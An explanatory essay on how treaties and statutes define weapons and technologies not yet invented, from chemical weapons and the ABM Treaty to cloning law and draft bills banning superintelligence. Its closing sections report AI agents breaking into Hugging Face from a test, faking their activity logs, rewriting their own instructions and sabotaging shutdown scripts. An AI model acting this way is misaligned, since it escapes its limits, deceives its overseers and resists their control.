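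Critics answered that police use tear gas to disperse a crowd, whereas an army may use it to force people into the open and then shoot them. A soldier who sees a cloud approaching can't tell which gas it is, and may retaliate with a worse one. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the ban covered chemical agents with direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

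Britain changed its mind in 1970, when its foreign secretary said that CS was less harmful than the tear gases of 1930 and therefore fell outside the Protocol. When the United States finally ratified the Protocol, President Ford renounced most first uses of herbicides and tear gas in war as a matter of policy, without conceding that the Protocol forbade them.

### Germs defined by purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins whenever their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A list of banned germs would have worked poorly, since a vaccine factory may have to grow the same bacteria as a weapons factory. As Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports, the treaty does not expressly ban use, but its parties declared in 1996 that using such weapons would violate it.

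Scientists made the first genetically engineered bacteria in 1973, a year after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The parties have repeatedly agreed that the treaty covers engineered organisms, and they have never had to amend its definition of biological weapons.

The treaty has no inspectorate, however, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the government blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government admitted the programme in 1992. The treaty's definition plainly covered the programme, but other countries could not inspect the laboratories.

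### A general rule with lists behind it

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as one that can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them temporarily by interfering with the way their bodies work. It counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

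The exception also requires the "types and quantities" to fit the stated purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's National Authority CWC, calls this an objective element alongside intent. A laboratory that says it tests gas masks can justify a few grams of nerve agent, but not five tonnes. Shells and other devices are weapons if they are "specifically designed" to harm through toxicity, a purpose test like the one for blinding lasers. Chemicals and devices count separately, so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon.

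The Convention also settled part of the Vietnam dispute. It allows police to use tear gas but bars armies from using it as a method of warfare. Its definition excludes chemicals that harm only plants, though the preamble recognises the existing ban on herbicides in war.

Three lists, called schedules, accompany the general rule. Schedule 1 contains agents with little or no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 2 falls between them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its *Annex on Chemicals* states that the lists identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The lists also name precursors, the ingredients of a weapon, much as some AI bills list traits that might lead to superintelligence.

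| Chemical | On the lists? | Lawful stock | Stock that is a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Schedule 1 | A few grams for testing gas masks | Tonnes for filling shells |
| Phosgene | Schedule 3 | A plastics factory's supply | The same gas, held for filling shells |
| Chlorine | No | A waterworks' supply | Cylinders for dropping on a town |
| A nerve agent that nobody has published | No | A trace amount for developing an antidote | A vial for an assassin |

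The chlorine row describes a real case. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine, the gas used at Ypres, is on none of the schedules, but the general rule covers it.

Inspectors need the lists because they can't inspect intentions. With a list, a factory manager knows which products to declare, and a government knows which plants to open to inspectors, before anyone does anything wrong. Lists also allow fixed limits, such as a ceiling of one tonne on a country's total stock of Schedule 1 chemicals. But they can be hard to use. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that some entries describe whole families of molecules, so a customs officer without training in chemistry may not be able to tell whether a substance belongs to one.

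### Novichok and the first change to the lists

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second poisoning that June, in nearby Amesbury, killed a woman. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret, and it was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

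The general purpose criterion covered the Novichok even though it was not on the lists, because putting a nerve agent on a door handle is not a permitted purpose. Russia denied involvement but asked for changes to the lists in April, which suggests that it did not consider unlisted agents lawful. The missing entry did matter for inspections, since no rule had required anyone to declare a Novichok as a Schedule 1 chemical.

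The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into Novichoks in 2011 but found only inconsistent claims about their structure. Listing a chemical requires evidence, and governments that have the evidence may not want to publish a recipe.

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of molecules, and Russia replied with a package of its own. Kelle calculates that the families in the joint proposal contain about 300 billion molecules, not counting those with ring-shaped chains, while Russia's version of the same two families contained seven. In the joint proposal, each molecule has four places that can hold any of 879 chains of up to ten carbon atoms. Two of the places can also hold a lone hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options for each. The other two share a nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter, and they allow 386,760 pairs. Kelle's total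 is 880 × 880 × 386,760.

Russia objected that the larger families might include fairly harmless substances. That would be a serious fault in a criminal definition, but under this treaty, listing a chemical leads to paperwork and inspections and doesn't automatically make it a weapon. The scientific advisers had also found no commercial use for any of the families they reviewed, so the broader wording placed little burden on industry. The wording also made it harder for a chemist to escape the list by adding a carbon atom.

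Changing a schedule is easier than amending the treaty, because a single vote against can block an amendment. The OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change, which takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. Russia objected, so the full conference of parties had to decide. On 27 November 2019 it adopted the joint proposal and most of Russia's, after Russia had dropped one group of chemicals that did not meet the criteria. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after Salisbury, and was the first to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997.

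In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. According to the OPCW, its structure combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The lists were out of date within three months of their first update, but the definition needed no change.

Novichoks are a weaker test of foresight than they may seem. Britain traced the Soviet programme to the 1970s, so the agents existed before the treaty, and its drafters mostly didn't know about them. The case does show that the criterion covers agents that their makers have kept secret.

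### Drugs that act on the brain

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces filled the building with an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl and then stormed it. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs.

Russia could say that rescuing hostages is law enforcement, a purpose the treaty permits. Opponents of such weapons answered that a drug strong enough to make a crowd unconscious cannot be given safely through the air, because some people inhale far more than others. Both sides accepted that the drugs were toxic chemicals but disagreed about how much the permitted purpose excused.

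The parties answered in December 2021 by relying on the condition about types and quantities. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) cites scientific advice that these drugs "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an aerosol", and declares their aerosol use inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, according to a US State Department compliance report, which says the effort was partly a response to fears that Russia and Iran were developing such drugs for attack.

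Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it banned, and said about 10,000 of them had uses in farming and medicine (TASS). But the decision expressly leaves other permitted purposes alone, so hospitals and pesticide makers are unaffected. Naming the chemicals would have repeated the problem with Novichoks. A better criticism is that the text covers only aerosols, so a police force could still argue that darts are allowed.

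The vote did not amend the treaty, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound. The loophole was in the list of permitted purposes, which includes the broad phrase "law enforcement," rather than in the definition of a toxic chemical. The decision came nineteen years after the siege.

### Proving what a poison was for

The quantity of a chemical helps reveal intent when a government prepares for war, because an army needs tonnes of gas and has no innocent explanation for that much. Quantity is almost useless as evidence of a planned assassination, which takes a few milligrams. Kelle observes that the negotiators of the 1980s mainly had wars between states in mind.

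On 14 February 2026 five European governments announced that Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs (Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*). Russia called the accusation absurd and argued that the substance falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Its envoy said toxins belong only under the biological treaty. That would suit Moscow, because complaints under that treaty go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

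The argument is weak because the chemical treaty covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin, and Schedule 1 lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Epibatidine is not on any schedule, so the case again depends on purpose. Researchers have studied it as a possible painkiller, and a laboratory could lawfully keep a small sample. The Czech Republic (2026) therefore argued from the circumstances, telling the OPCW's council that there was no "plausible benign explanation" for the presence of epibatidine in a Russian prisoner.

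An inference like that may persuade other governments, but it does not identify who gave the order. The OPCW confirmed the poison in the Skripal case and in Navalny's 2020 poisoning but did not formally find Russia in breach. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries used the treaty's clarification procedure to question Russia about Navalny, and Kelle reports that the documents Russia sent back did not address their concerns.

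The treaty also lets a party demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, though none ever has. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that such an inspection would probably find nothing in the epibatidine case. He thinks a chemist made the poison in an ordinary laboratory, and that the staff could easily have removed every trace before inspectors arrived.

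## Clauses written to reach technology not yet invented

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so it covers poisons that no chemist has made yet. Other drafters have described the technology they knew and added a phrase to cover whatever might come next, such as "analogous" materials in the 1925 Geneva Protocol. A later court or government then has to decide what counts as similar.

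### Balloons and "other new methods"

Armies had used balloons on a small scale before 1899, and people were already speculating about aircraft in war. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* traces the ban to a Russian proposal for the first Hague peace conference. The final text, in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)*, forbade states to drop bombs or fire projectiles from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature". The word "new" seems to exclude howitzers, which could already drop shells on people from above.

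An aeroplane dropping a bomb fits that phrase easily, but the ban lasted only five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for a time limit because better balloons might one day hit their targets accurately and so shorten wars. The ban ended on 4 September 1905, according to Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, a Dutch government record. The Wright brothers had made their first powered flight less than two years earlier, and no army yet had a bomber.

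Governments renewed the ban in 1907 until "the close of the Third Peace Conference", as the FCDO's *Declaration prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) translates it. The First World War intervened and that conference never met, so the ban has no end date. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907) still lists it as in force.

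The renewed ban bound only the states that joined it, and only in wars among themselves. France, Germany, Italy and Russia had all accepted the 1899 text but stayed out of the renewal. The ban therefore did not apply when Italian airmen bombed Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911, or when German airships bombed London a few years later, though its wording would have covered both. The expiry of the 1899 text let the governments most interested in aircraft leave just as aircraft became useful.

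### Lasers in orbit and "other physical principles"

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. According to the preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons (reprinted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). The defences of the time used interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but both governments were already researching lasers.

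Article II of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and introduces a list of three components with the words "currently consisting of". Article III permits a few fixed sites on land, and Article V forbids developing, testing or deploying systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Under Agreed Statement D, in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), if systems "based on other physical principles" were "created in the future", the United States and the Soviet Union would have to discuss and agree specific limits on them.

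In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in orbit. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television on 6 October 1985 that the treaty allowed governments to develop and test defences based on new physical concepts, and banned only their deployment. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had supplied the legal argument. People called this the "broad" reading because it left governments more freedom, and the traditional reading became the "narrow" one.

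| Device | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missile on a mobile launcher | No development, testing or deployment | No development, testing or deployment |
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Testing allowed; deployment only by agreement | Testing allowed; deployment only by agreement |
| Laser in orbit | No development, testing or deployment | Testing allowed; deployment only by agreement |

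Supporters of the broad reading treated the three listed components as the definition itself. A laser is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar, so they held that only Statement D applied to it. Under Statement D, the governments would discuss limits after someone had created such a system. Nitze noted in an October 1985 memo, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that both governments accepted that "create" could include development and testing. A 1987 paper, also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, added that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered lasers.

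Defenders of the narrow reading relied on the word "currently". An American negotiator, Raymond Garthoff, had proposed it in December 1971 so that the list of three components would only illustrate the technology of the day. The Soviet negotiators accepted it over objections within their own delegation. Statement D was not superfluous, because the negotiators had agreed on it before they finished Article III and because it adds a test, under which a new device counts only if it can substitute for one of the three components.

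The narrow reading was better, because the broad reading would have let each side develop in orbit the kind of system the treaty was supposed to prevent. But Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, considered the legal point ambiguous and worried more about consistency. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviets argued that Agreed Statement F permits large radars for tracking objects in space. The American accusation depended on reading Statement F in light of the whole treaty, so Washington could hardly insist on reading Statement D by itself.

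On 11 October 1985, in the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, Reagan called the broad reading "fully justified" but moot, because the programme would stay within the narrow reading. He correctly argued that the Soviet Union had resisted the American position on future technology during the negotiations, but its objections mainly concerned deployment at fixed sites on land, not testing in space.

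No court had the authority to settle the argument, so Congress settled it in practice by refusing, from 1987, to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Clinton administration then declared the narrow reading correct (Malamud, 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). The treaty ended on 13 June 2002 after the United States withdrew, according to NTI. Nobody had put a working antimissile laser into orbit by then, but the clause did restrain the American programme. Reagan wrote that keeping to the narrow reading had made the programme slower and more expensive.

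According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, the delegation's former legal adviser, agreed about fifteen years after the negotiations that the dispute missed the real issue, which was what counts as a component. Nitze described a Soviet scientist's idea of setting numerical thresholds for lasers, as the treaty already did for radars. The treaty limited radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. A radar emitting 30,000 watts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at that limit.

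The governments later used numbers to address a different gap, the border between strategic defences and defences against shorter-range missiles. Under the agreements described in the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the treaty would not limit systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The agreements never took effect.

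### Embryos without fertilisation

The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". The Act made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Its drafters anticipated cloning and banned one method, replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo.

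The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an adult cell. The 1990 ban on cloning did not cover this method because it starts with an egg. The result was also arguably not an embryo under the Act, because no sperm is involved.

Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, took that argument to court, hoping to show that the regulator had no power to license research on cloned embryos. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, decided on 15 November 2001, Mr Justice Crane agreed with him. As the UK Government explained, the judgment also meant that the regulator could no longer block reproductive cloning by refusing a licence.

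Nineteen days after a court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the existing licensing law, the UK Parliament passed the emergency *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*. The Act made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Because this wording exempted only the familiar method, it covered techniques that nobody had thought of. The Act did not cover laboratory work, so anyone could make cloned embryos without a licence until the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling, about nine weeks after it was made.

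In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (January 2002), the appeal judges were willing to adopt a "strained" reading of a statute if it was viable and plainly necessary to carry out Parliament's intention. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reached the same result in March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn described statutes as generally "always speaking", meaning courts may apply their words to present conditions. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that follows fertility law, the judges read "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when regulation starts, not how an embryo must come about. The word "embryo" kept its ordinary meaning, which includes a cloned embryo.

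Another article by the Progress Educational Trust points out an apparent contradiction. The Lords read the ban on one cloning method strictly, so that it did not cover the Dolly method, but read the definition of an embryo loosely. The wording probably explains the difference. A judge can treat "fertilisation is complete" as a remark about timing, but a ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell doesn't describe an operation on an egg. Even so, the loose reading widened a criminal offence, since unlicensed work on embryos is a crime. An American court applying the rule of lenity might well have rejected that reading.

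Parliament soon stopped relying on the Lords' reading and changed the definition itself. The definition in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* covers all live human embryos "regardless of the manner of their creation". Ministers can add to it by regulation if developments in science or medicine make that desirable, but they cannot add anything that contains non-human DNA. The 2008 Act also replaced the 2001 Act with a rule that only a "permitted embryo", one made from an egg and sperm, may be placed in a woman.

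### Embryo models

Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that organise themselves much like an early embryo, without using eggs, sperm or cloning. In 2023 several laboratories reported human models that resembled embryos about two weeks old. These models are useful for studying miscarriage because they are easier to obtain than embryos and may not be embryos in law.

The 2008 wording does little to settle whether embryo models are embryos. It defines an embryo as a "live human embryo", which assumes that readers already know what an embryo is. The added phrase "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo" applies only to eggs, and a model starts from stem cells. If a model is not an embryo, the rule about permitted embryos does not forbid placing it in a woman, which is surely the case Parliament would most want to cover. The version of the Act in force in the UK in June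 2024 did not mention embryo models. The following month, the Progress Educational Trust and researchers at Cambridge published a voluntary code for work on them.

Australian legislators chose a definition that depends less on intuition. The federal *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* already covered embryos whose development began "by other means" than fertilisation. The New South Wales *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* now includes "any other process that initiates organised development" of an entity with a human genome. The entity must have the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that forms at about 14 days and marks where the body will develop.

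| | UK 1990 text, High Court | UK 1990 text, House of Lords | UK 2008 text | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo from egg and sperm | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Cloned embryo | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Stem-cell model | Outside | Unclear | Unclear, unless ministers add it | Inside, if it could reach the 14-day stage |

In 2021 Australia's national licensing committee applied the country's definition to iBlastoids, models that researchers at Monash University had made from reprogrammed skin cells. It decided that they counted as embryos, so work on them needed a licence. But potential is hard to prove, because the direct test would be to let the model develop, which the law restricts. Regulators must therefore infer potential from the model's structure and genes. A researcher could also keep a model outside the definition by disabling a gene it needs to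 form a primitive streak. That may be sensible if the concern is creating entities that could become people, but not if it is growing something with a heartbeat or nerve tissue.

A British court would face the same question about purpose. In 2003 the Lords could easily see why Parliament would want to regulate a cloned embryo, because it might become a baby just as a fertilised one might. A court would have much less reason to infer that Parliament would want to regulate a model that looks like an embryo but cannot develop.

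### Guns and a piece of steel

In the 1980s the Austrian company Glock began selling a pistol with a plastic frame, and American newspapers called it the "Hijacker Special", according to The Trace (2024). Congress wrote a definition that does not depend on what a gun is made of, instead of banning plastic frames.

The US *Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988* bans guns that are harder for a metal detector to detect than a reference object called the Security Exemplar, which contains 3.7 ounces (about 105 grams) of a specified stainless steel in a shape resembling a handgun. Officials set a walk-through detector so that it detects the Exemplar, then test the gun without its grips, stocks and magazines. The act also requires the gun's main parts to show their true shape on an airport X-ray machine. Manufacturers of plastic parts can meet this rule by mixing in barium sulphate, which shows up on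 X-rays.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act* (2024) notes that the law banned no mass-produced gun when Congress passed it, not even the Glock, which contained enough steel. The law's detectability test first mattered to a new technology 25 years later, in May 2013, when a Texas group called Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator. This pistol was made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic, with a nail as its firing pin. The definition covered it without amendment, and the designers told people to insert a six-ounce block of steel to comply.

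The block exposed a weakness in the definition, which doesn't require the steel to be part of the working gun. The owner can remove the steel before reaching a checkpoint, and the detector will not find the gun, although possessing it in that state is a crime. The US Congress' *Undetectable Firearms Modernization Act* (2025), a bill from June 2025, would drop the Exemplar and require detectable material in the gun's major components.

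The definition also depends on how checkpoints work. The 1988 Act tells officials to lower the required amount of steel as detectors improve, but the Congressional Research Service still listed the amount as 3.7 ounces in 2024. Rick Vasquez, a former federal firearms expert, told The Trace that enforcement is largely symbolic because modern scanners can also find non-metallic threats. Even so, courts convicted 146 people under the law's penalty clause between 2000 and 2022, though the charge was rarely the main one.

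### What expiry dates have done

The 1988 Act was to lapse ten years after it took effect, but Congress has kept extending it. *Public Law 108–174* (2003) changed the term from 15 years to 25, and *Public Law 113–57* (2013) changed it to 35. The president signed each on 9 December, a day before the ban would have expired. After some short extensions, a March 2024 spending law extended the ban until 2031.

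Paul Ohm argues for laws that expire because they make the legislature think again. The ban's 2013 deadline came seven months after the Liberator, an ideal time to deal with the removable block. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted to expand the law, but the gun lobby NRA-ILA (2013) opposed any expansion, including to gun parts or "the development of new technologies". The deadline strengthened the opponents of change, because supporters had to accept the old text or risk losing the whole ban. Congress changed only the date.

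An expiry date is even riskier in a treaty, as the balloon ban showed, because each government can decline to renew. It suits a ban that drafters think they may regret, which is why Crozier wanted one. But drafters who expect the danger to grow would do better with a power to update the definition, like the one British ministers have had since 2009.

### Measurement, judges and lists of what is allowed

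The steel test worked on the Liberator because it measures what Congress cared about, whether a checkpoint will detect the gun. It still applies when inventors change the material or manufacturing method. Few dangers have such a convenient test. The 14-day stage in Australian law comes closest among these cases, but it depends on what an entity could become, and a laboratory can measure only its present state.

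Without a physical test, the outcome depended on who interpreted the words. In Britain, a court with authority over both sides could adopt a strained reading and make it binding. The ABM Treaty had clearer words about the future than the 1990 Act did, yet the argument over them lasted eight years because one of the parties was also interpreting them. Treaty drafters therefore have more reason than legislators to spell out what "similar" means.

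Another approach avoids describing future technology by banning everything that is not on a list. The 1972 London Convention listed materials that ships must not dump at sea. Its 1996 Protocol reverses this, as Gupta and colleagues explain, by listing the few things ships may dump and banning the rest, including substances whose effects on the sea nobody knows. Britain's emergency law on cloning used the same method when it permitted only fertilisation. Such a rule can't fall behind new inventions, but it forbids harmless ones until someone amends the list. That drawback is minor for dumping waste, and it was minor for making babies by methods that did not yet exist. It would be much more serious for a general-purpose technology, because nobody could list all its permitted uses.

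## Defining superintelligence and self-improving AI in draft laws

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to describe the system they want to ban, because nobody could list every permitted use of a general-purpose AI. Four recent texts attempt this. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. The draft treaty that cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent dates from the same year. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, and British lawmakers put forward an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the American and British bills to fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

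| Text | What it treats as superintelligence | What depends on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal), 2025 | AI that works alone for long periods, performs at a superhuman level and could change itself to escape control | What the government must study |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Very little, because the ban uses compute limits |
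| S. 5493 (Sanders–Casar), 2026 | AI that exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban with prison terms |
| British bill, 2026 | AI that could render human authorities ineffective | A ban |

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is narrow because a system must have several traits at once. Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, lists them as long-term autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance, and a potential to change its own functions in ways that escape human control. A chess program does not qualify because it does only one thing. A model that outperforms people at most office work also does not qualify if it needs a new instruction every few minutes.

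A vague definition would do little harm, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. The bill would require the Energy Department to test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would fine companies that refuse to comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, the programme would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. A vague definition might make the department's report longer, but it wouldn't expose anyone to prison. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" may matter more in practice. It covers loss of control and "scheming behavior", including attempts, and doesn't require injury, so it would have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

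The draft treaty defines superintelligence by the ability to destroy humanity, but it presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The limits are 10²⁴ operations in total and 10²³ for training after the main run. Inspectors would only have to count operations, not decide whether a particular model could destroy humanity. The drawback is that the treaty would forbid many models that plainly could not do so.

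The wording of S. 5493 matters much more because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors' outline of the bill also includes a "corporate death penalty."

### Three weeks of redrafting

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 with a one-page outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The outline defined superintelligence as a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced on 23 September, as Stan describes it, covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only matches humans, or beats them in a broad range that falls short of most, no longer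 qualifies.

The first wording would probably have banned products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that AGI generally means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence means AI that surpasses it. Because the outline said "match or exceed", its ban on superintelligence would also have covered AGI, including Astra if Brockman was right.

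The sponsors may not have meant this. Their press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The September bill is closer to that phrase.

Dropping "match" may change less than it seems to. Suppose a model prepares tax returns as accurately as a good accountant but takes one minute per return instead of three hours. If "performance" includes speed, the model exceeds the accountant. AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can do, so a system that equals people in quality would often exceed them overall. A drafter who wanted to keep AGI outside the ban would have to say that speed and cost don't count.

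The bill also needs to specify which humans a model is compared with. Today's models write better code than most adults, because most adults can't program. The comparison is much closer with professional programmers, and closer still with the best specialist in each field. A model could surpass most adults years before it surpassed the best specialists.

The phrase "most domains or tasks" raises a counting problem. Suppose a list has 100 tasks in ten domains, and a system outperforms people throughout four domains that together contain 70 of the tasks but does worse than people in the other six. It exceeds people in most tasks but not in most domains. The word "or" suggests that the system still meets the definition, so whoever draws up the list has considerable control over what the law bans.

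Legal scholars use similar definitions without these difficulties. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". That is clear enough to tell readers what an article is about, but a criminal court would have to decide what "generally" means.

On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the change leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the new term to its whole programme of AI research and testing on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017). The change would not affect S. 5493, which defines its own term. But a bill that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would invite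 the argument that it also banned ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

### Systems that could take power

The second part of the Sanders–Casar definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system can meet this test while being worse than people at most tasks, if it is good enough at the few that matter, such as hacking, persuasion or running factories. The test is closer to what the sponsors fear than a count of domains. It also resembles the draft treaty's definition, although the treaty mentions only destruction.

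The outline of 3 September had a looser version, which covered disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government can be much milder than seizing power, and a program that spread convincing lies about an election might arguably do it. Press accounts of the introduced text mention destruction and disempowerment but not the government.

The requirement that a system can "execute" its plan narrows this part of the definition considerably. A biology model might design a virus that could kill millions, but it could not release one without laboratories or helpers. The same model would come closer to meeting the definition if its owner connected it to an automated laboratory. A system's ability to carry out a plan therefore depends partly on what it can access and who is willing to help it, and the developer may control neither after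 releasing the weights.

The British bill's test is whether a system could render human authorities ineffective. A system could do that to one country without threatening humanity, so the British ban applies sooner than one that requires the ability to disempower humanity. In 2022 a criminal group's ransomware disabled so many Costa Rican government systems that the president declared a national emergency, although the police and courts kept working. An AI that could do the same on its own might meet the British test, but it would fall short of disempowering humanity.

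The result also depends on what "authorities" means. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in the July break-in. If authorities include the staff responsible for a system, the agents made them ineffective for that time, and the British ban would cover systems that exist today. If the word means governments, the agents did not come close to making them ineffective. The second reading is more natural for a security bill, but a drafter could make it explicit by writing "the government of any country".

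Because the test is tied to authorities, and a government with well-defended computers is harder to disable, an AI system might become legal when officials improved their security. This makes some sense, because the danger would have fallen, but a developer can't know in advance how well each government protects itself.

### Six precursor characteristics

A ban on finished superintelligence might apply too late, so S. 5493 also bans steps towards it. According to Del Schlangen's critical reading in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill uses the term "precursor characteristic" for any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them.

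The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. In their announcement, the sponsors also proposed to ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", which is probably the sixth trait.

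| Trait | What existing systems have done |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Contributed to faster progress at Anthropic, and led part of its research under supervision |
| Hacking past restrictions | Broken into Hugging Face from an OpenAI test; Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged break-ins by their AI |
| Uplift for weapons design | Designed working viruses that infect bacteria, in a 2025 experiment |
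| Deceiving humans | Faked parts of their activity logs in the July incident |
| Modifying their own functions | Rewritten their own stored instructions and notes between tasks |
| Subverting shutdown (probable sixth trait) | Sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, in Palisade Research's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 |

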